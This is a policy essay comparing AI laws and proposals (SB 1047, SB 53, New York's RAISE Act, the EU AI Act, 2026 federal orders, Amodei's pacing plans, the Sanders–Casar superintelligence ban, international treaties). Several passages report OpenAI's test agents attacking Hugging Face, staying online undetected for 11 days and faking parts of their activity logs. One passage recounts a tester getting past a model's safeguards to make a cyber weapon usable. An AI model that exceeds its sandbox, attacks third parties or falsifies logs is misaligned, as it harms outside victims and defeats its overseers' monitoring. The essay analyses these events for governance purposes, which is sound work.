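Legislators could respond to both objections by writing conditional rules now, with most duties taking effect only when an AI system reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called such arrangements "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already works this way, but the company can rewrite it. A law could require a developer to protect a model's weights against theft, and forbid it from publishing them, if the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

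Legislators would not need to predict when a model will have this ability or how it will work. If LeCun is right that LLMs are a dead end, developers would have to pay for little beyond regular tests. If Amodei is right, the law would already be in place when it was needed. Conditional rules should also take less time away from work on present harms than rules that apply in full immediately, although somebody would still have to develop and run the tests.

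Someone must measure the trigger, however, and this is the main weakness of conditional rules. Many laws avoid the difficulty by using training compute, which is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. TasteVal shows how hard it can be to measure a capability directly. Imagine a law that applied once a model was better than the best human experts at choosing experiments. A regulator might have to work with these results from Jaffe and Sherburn:

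| Model and test | Efficiency compared with experts | Plausible range | Has it passed the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, seven problems | 2.25 | 1.16–4.29 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, seven problems | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 | Probably |
| Claude Opus 5.0, four problems | 1.12 | 0.64–1.85 | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.0, the same four problems with the scoring method hidden | 0.54 | 0.23–1.34 | Probably not |

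The last two rows describe the same model. Hiding the scoring method made the test more like real research, where nobody provides a reliable score, but roughly halved the model's measured efficiency. The comparison with the experts is slightly unfair to the model, since they could see their scores. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would have good arguments for using the harder version.

Making Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments increased the cost by 53% and appeared to raise its efficiency by 38%, though the gain could have been chance. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much to spend on finding out what a model can do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, so the table gives their results for seven. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, but a regulator might worry that someone could find a way round them.

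The trigger must also leave time to act. Suppose officials test a model's successors every six months and want the duties to begin before any of them reaches a dangerous level. If the capability doubles every three months, it can quadruple between tests. A measurement might also be too low by a factor of about two, as the upper end of the range for Opus 5.5 suggests. To be safe, officials would have to set the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level. If the capability doubled every 14 months instead, they could set it at more than a third. Officials who don't know which rate to expect would need the lower trigger, which would impose duties on more harmless models.

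The developer can measure a model best, because it has full access to the model and knows how to get its best performance. But it also has a reason to prefer a low score. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators, such as METR, inside frontier companies, with much the same access as employees. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, report incidents, and check that the company keeps its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons. Anthropic has committed to this arrangement, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. Without that requirement, a company could withdraw the evaluators' access just as a model was approaching the trigger.

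## How do laws reach an AI system before it becomes a product?

The duties in a product law can begin when a company sells something, but a law that applies earlier needs another trigger. Legislators and officials have mainly used the amount of computation in a training run, a model's measured abilities, the size of the company, and the company's own use of the model. Each of these triggers misses some systems it was meant to cover.

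### Counting computation

The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by six times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes during training. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

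Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies only above 10<sup>26</sup>. This model's training would use about six times the EU threshold but only about 60% of California's.

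AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces California's law, which also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes another six. The developer in this example would reach California's threshold after generating and learning from another 10 trillion tokens. It might not know at the start whether it would need that many tokens, so the law covers companies that have used enough computation to reach the threshold and those that intend to.

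Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is a poor guide to danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly among the most advanced. Developers had made them by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to existing models. Ball also estimates that training methods become about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, then in 18 months developers could use less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today.

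As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies, including small ones that may be unable to comply. The same threshold can miss some dangerous models while covering many harmless ones.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California nearly passed a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. If the finished model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a disaster, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training and testing.

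*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes further requirements, including annual outside audits and a duty to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. Opponents warned that the bill would damage open-source AI and make companies liable for failing to follow best practices that did not exist yet. Supporters answered that most developers had already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Kohler and Klaus add that American law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products do not hurt people. That is a good defence of the general duty, but the shutdown and protocol requirements would have gone further by applying before anyone was hurt.

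Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

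Newsom's complaint about settings is much like Andrew Ng's argument that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. But his worry about small models supports regulating the models themselves. If a small model could be dangerous in almost any setting, legislators need a better way to choose which models to cover, not a rule about applications. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and gives no more weight to how people use the model. This suggests that he objected more to the duties the earlier bill imposed than to how it determined which models were covered.

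Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He is probably right, since the bill's duties began before training. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had a sandbox and a court would have had to decide whether reasonable care required a better one.

### What California and New York require

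SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, took effect on 1 January 2026 and mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Legislators weakened it to satisfy opponents. According to the California State Assembly, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases the model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers can meet this requirement through the system cards many of them already publish. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

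Under SB 53, a large developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

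Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act, SB 53, "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the law, because California can penalise a large company for breaking its own framework. But the company decides what to promise, and can promise less later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others do with their models.

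The rules on internal use are necessary because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company need not publish a report on a model it keeps to itself. For such a model, the state relies on confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services every quarter or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

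SB 53 does not define internal use. An employee who writes code with an unreleased model is clearly using it internally, but it is less clear whether testing the model counts. This matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report that attack as a "critical safety incident". Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack would qualify only if the agents had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls or monitoring and this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like such deception. SB 53 excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The company could still argue that the risk of a catastrophe had not materially increased.

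State lawmakers told Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following state law. Confidential reports make compliance hard for outsiders to judge, so the state depends partly on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

In his lawsuit over the attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. That could violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's published framework. But the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

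New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

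In practice, the California and New York laws differ most in how quickly companies must report incidents. OpenAI began investigating the Hugging Face attack on 19 July. If the attack was reportable and nobody was in imminent physical danger, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 22 July. Under both laws, the time starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can lawfully report very late. OpenAI's agents had been online since 8 July, 11 days before the company began investigating.

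Congress could override both laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create national rules for AI and temporarily displace some state laws. A president cannot displace state laws by executive order alone. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act might provide such a rule. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

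### What the EU requires

The EU goes further than California or New York by telling developers what to do about the risks they find. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from attack.

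The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can try to persuade the European Commission that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or reach. This answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since small models are not automatically exempt, but the Commission still has to notice that a small model is dangerous.

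A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. But most of the other duties depend on the model reaching the European market. The Act excludes research and development before that point, so a company that never releases its model may have few duties under these rules. In practice, a company that plans to sell a model in Europe has to do much of the work during development, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

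The law is also unclear about internal use. The legislators explained that a model does not count as on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's next commercial model is arguably essential to providing a product, but no court has decided the question.

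These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

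### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball would rather regulate companies than models, an approach called entity-based regulation. He argues that models are awkward to regulate because developers change their weights almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously. A company is easier to identify and lasts longer. Rules for companies could also cover their security and research practices and every model they build, including those they only use internally.

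The incidents of 2026 support this argument. OpenAI's failures at Hugging Face involved more than one model and included weak monitoring, a poor sandbox and staff who did not recognise earlier warnings. An assessment of any single model would probably have missed some of these failures.

SB 53 is already partly entity-based because its heavier duties depend on revenue. This spares small companies, but two companies with equally dangerous models can have very different duties if one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million. A start-up that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on training but had no revenue would still have to report incidents, but it would not face the Act's financial penalties, which apply only to large developers. The exemption therefore gives the most relief to companies that do advanced research and sell nothing, which product law also fails to cover.

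Critics of entity-based rules also disagree about which companies the rules favour. A revenue threshold burdens established companies and spares their new rivals, but regulation may also bring privileges. In Ball's own proposal, companies could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify their safety practices, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A large company could easily afford certification, while a small competitor might have to go without the protection. Ball hopes to limit costs by letting several certifiers compete. They might compete by being lenient, so he includes safeguards against this.

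Entity-based regulation also conflicts more directly with LeCun's position than a compute threshold does, because rules about a company's research practices could affect everyone who works there, not only those involved in a large training run.

### Federal practice in 2026

The US federal government has tried to use measured capability to decide which AI models it seeks early access to. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted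 partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

A test of cyber abilities fits the danger better than a count of operations, but it would miss a model that was poor at hacking and good at designing pathogens. Because the test is secret, developers may have to ask the government whether their models are covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful, describing the test as a foundation on which a later government could build compulsory rules.

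Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

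The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first seeking public comment on a new rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet is probably not an export, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on Claude's answers and so obtain some of the technology without seeing the weights. That concern is real, but the department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt ordinary compiled software, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

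Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. But customers never receive the weights of a hosted model, so a rule covering only weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The developer's computers are such a chokepoint for a hosted model, and the order took effect the same evening.

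According to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the shutdown lasted 18 days and Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Other accounts date its return to 1 July.

On 26 June, while the models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wider release. Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were choosing who received early access to new models, a decision developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

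Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional. Conner is a political opponent of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

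The description fits Anthropic's case almost literally, since the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created a compulsory licensing system without authority from Congress. But the practical effect was similar, and in some ways an informal system is worse for developers, because a licensing law would normally set the standard a model had to meet and let the company appeal.

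Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Dario Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein and Conner both want Congress to create a proper process. Until it does, a developer's treatment may depend partly on its relations with the administration. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk".

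### Which of these rules regulate research?

None of these measures requires government permission to train a model. Some regulate how developers carry out research, while others only require developers to disclose information about it.

| Measure | Trigger | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compute and cost | Would have required security, a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before training |
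| SB 53 | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Mostly disclosure, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Compute and company size | Mostly disclosure, with faster incident reports |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Compute, or designation by the Commission | Compulsory evaluation and risk reduction for models headed for the European market |
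| June 2026 executive order | Secret test of cyber abilities | None that is compulsory |
| Commerce Department's letter | Two named models | Barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from using them |

LeCun would have good reason to object to SB 1047, which regulated research directly. He has less reason to object to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which let a developer run almost any experiment it is willing to describe in its framework. The EU's rules are closer to product regulation that starts before release, because they affect commercial development and largely leave alone research that never leads to a release. The export order targeted finished models, but it is the only one of these measures that stopped particular researchers from working with a model.

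California could still extend SB 53 to cover research. According to Goryachev, OpenAI asked the state's legislators on 22 August 2026 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants officials to have the power to investigate serious incidents. Both proposals would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, whether or not those tests counted as internal use.

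## Should development of the most advanced systems be slowed, capped or banned?

A company in California or the European Union can train an AI model of any size without government permission. Some people who disagree with LeCun want to change that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to slow frontier development and be able to stop a dangerous training run. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to ban superintelligence, and the campaigner Andrea Miotti wants an international treaty against it.

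### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In 2025, Anthropic had supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In June 2026, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had wanted to learn more about the dangers before asking for tougher rules, because a law written too early might have missed them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for governments to regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft.

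Under his June plan, independent assessors would test every model above a compute threshold. They would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research in ways that made those dangers worse. The assessors could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release, presumably until the developer had made it safe enough to pass.

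In the same essay, Amodei almost reverses LeCun's division between products and research. He wants stricter rules for frontier models but, in medicine at least, faster approval of the products they help create. He expects AI to discover many new drugs, and he worries more about regulators delaying them than about regulators missing dangers. He wants the Food and Drug Administration to decide now what evidence it would need to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests.

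In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei proposed slowing development in three steps. First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check that the other was complying. Amodei concedes that parts of the second step are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products.

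In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for "pacing" development and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He warns that if development stopped, an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and people would lose the technology's benefits. He also believes developers can make the technology safe, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

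Amodei therefore still relies on iterative engineering. He wants developers to use the extra time to study why current models misbehave and to improve the next ones. He disagrees with LeCun mainly about how fast engineers should go and who should supervise them. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to both men, since lessons from models too weak to overpower people may not hold for stronger ones. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

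The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A frontier company would have to assess the risks every time it started training a new model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed assessors would test its models, and it would have to accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles would limit how quickly AI could improve itself and how quickly the whole industry could advance.

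The most important change since June is that the government could block internal training and use as well as release. That would have mattered at OpenAI, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

### Speed limits on self-improvement

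AI already speeds up AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, but METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

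Amodei accepts some of this. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. One way would be to make a company wait, after finishing a significantly more capable model, before using it to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei suggests the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

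For example, suppose a company's existing models would need 180 days to develop the next one, and a newly finished model works twice as fast. If the company can use the new model immediately, the work takes 90 days. If it must wait 14 days before using the new model, the work takes 97 days, because the old models work for 14 days and the new model does their remaining 166 days of work in 83. With a 90-day wait, the work takes 135 days. In general, the delay is the wait multiplied by 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times faster the new model works.

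The rule would therefore have little effect while new models were only slightly better at research, but a much larger effect if they became dramatically better. If each model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would allow only about four new models a year, however fast they became. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

Embedded evaluators could check which models the engineers were using. Deciding which models the rule covered would be harder, since a company could train a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. The wait would also end on a fixed date, even if no one had shown that the model was safe.

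Amodei's fifth principle tries to deal with this. It would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This is a better condition for ending a restriction than a date, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a matching improvement. Developers can measure a model's progress in mathematics far more easily than its progress in safety.

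Anthropic has also postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They show that a leading company can slow down voluntarily, but Anthropic can speed up again at any time.

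### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill in September 2026.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower bar than the term usually implies, which is AI far beyond human ability. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

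A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it was breaking the law, because people might disagree about whether the first part already describes existing models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Epoch's researchers would probably disagree, since none of the models they tested could do their staff's work to the usual standard.

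The bill would also ban any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, fund, use or possess such a system, so the ban would presumably apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits.

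Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It notes that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list. This criticism is convincing. Deception alone would probably be enough for a ban, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the July attack.

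Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but its list of traits makes it hard to see how it would allow the most capable general-purpose models. The sponsors could answer that today's frontier models are part of the problem, and that their proposed regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But a developer probably could not remove a general ability to deceive while leaving the model able to write fiction or play poker.

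*Reason* also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments already restrict explosives and nuclear material before anyone is hurt. However, a ban based on potential harm must clearly describe what it prohibits, especially when the penalties are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. According to *Reason*, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

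The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules for development and for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. Because the pause has no fixed length, an administration could prolong it by setting up the department slowly or end it quickly by setting weak rules.

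*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents the pause as a way to make companies keep their word. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and the office says none had taken meaningful steps to act on those promises. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training for two weeks in August, though only after its agents had attacked another company.

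In November, Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" that would ban recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He thought it might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Amodei would let a company use a new model for research after a few months. Casar's temporary ban would allow no self-improvement at all, so it depends even more on a clear line between an AI system that helps engineers with research and one that replaces them.

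The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their bill. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, called for "a more measured approach".

### A treaty against superintelligence

A ban in one country would not prevent superintelligence elsewhere. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs the non-profit ControlAI, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international prohibition. He does not think regulators can make superintelligence safe by testing it before release, because he sees no technical solution that would keep people in control of AI far more capable than they are. His proposal, published in the magazine *Persuasion*, gives no condition for lifting the ban.

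Miotti thinks governments could enforce a treaty because advanced AI depends on a few companies and enormous data centres. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces, and Nvidia supplies most of the leading designs. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

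*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. These restrictions would last until developers could proceed safely, and people could still use current, safe AI applications. Governments would keep track of chips and verify what each large group of them is doing, because satellites can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

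According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, governments would monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and prohibit any above 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit for post-training would be 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The treaty would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would leave out most household computers.

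A rough calculation shows why 16 chips might be a sensible threshold. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the monitoring level and almost five years to reach the absolute limit, so a small secret cluster would be nearly useless for exceeding that limit.

But the cap would become less effective as training methods improved. If they became five times as efficient each year, as Ball's estimate seems to imply, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match today's 10<sup>26</sup> in just under three years. If the aim is to keep the technology from advancing, this is a strong reason to restrict research as well. The treaty's research restrictions are also where it conflicts most sharply with LeCun's view, because they would prohibit some research regardless of who did it or whether they meant to sell anything. Compliance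 would be harder to verify for research than for computing, since developing a new training method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips.

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that technical progress could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Miotti also thinks time is limited, because better algorithms and smaller chips could eventually make monitoring impossible. In September he renewed his call for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, writing that governments should not wait for "another warning shot".

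| Proposal | What it restricts | Who verifies it | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release of dangerous models | A government agency or authorised assessors | The model meets the standard |
| Amodei, September | The pace of frontier development | Embedded evaluators; not settled between countries | No fixed condition |
| Amodei, November: waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research | Embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days pass |
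| Amodei, November: capability thresholds | Training and deployment | Government agencies or licensed assessors | Matching gains in safety and security |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Advanced AI development | A new federal department | The department is running and has set its rules |
| Sanders and Casar: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | The same department | Nothing; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
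| Miotti | Superintelligence worldwide | Governments, by monitoring chips and data centres | No stated condition |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and dangerous research | A US–China coalition, by tracking chips and inspecting sites | Development can continue without the risks |

### Would China comply?

A common objection to all these proposals is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States intended to stay ahead. Amodei also takes the competition seriously and, according to Parekh, estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China.

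Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, and repeated delays would use up more. In the earlier example, a 90-day waiting period added 45 days to the development of each model, so a six-month lead would be gone after four models if China did not also slow down. The Sanders–Casar pause could use up the lead even sooner, because it would begin whether or not China agreed to pause.

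Amodei wants to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, and preventing them from copying American models by training on those models' answers. Anthropic has also argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If these measures work, American companies can be more careful without falling behind. But the measures also make cooperation with China harder, since its leaders may see a safety agreement as another attempt to hold their country back.

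Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model does not automatically produce military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and many other factors. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

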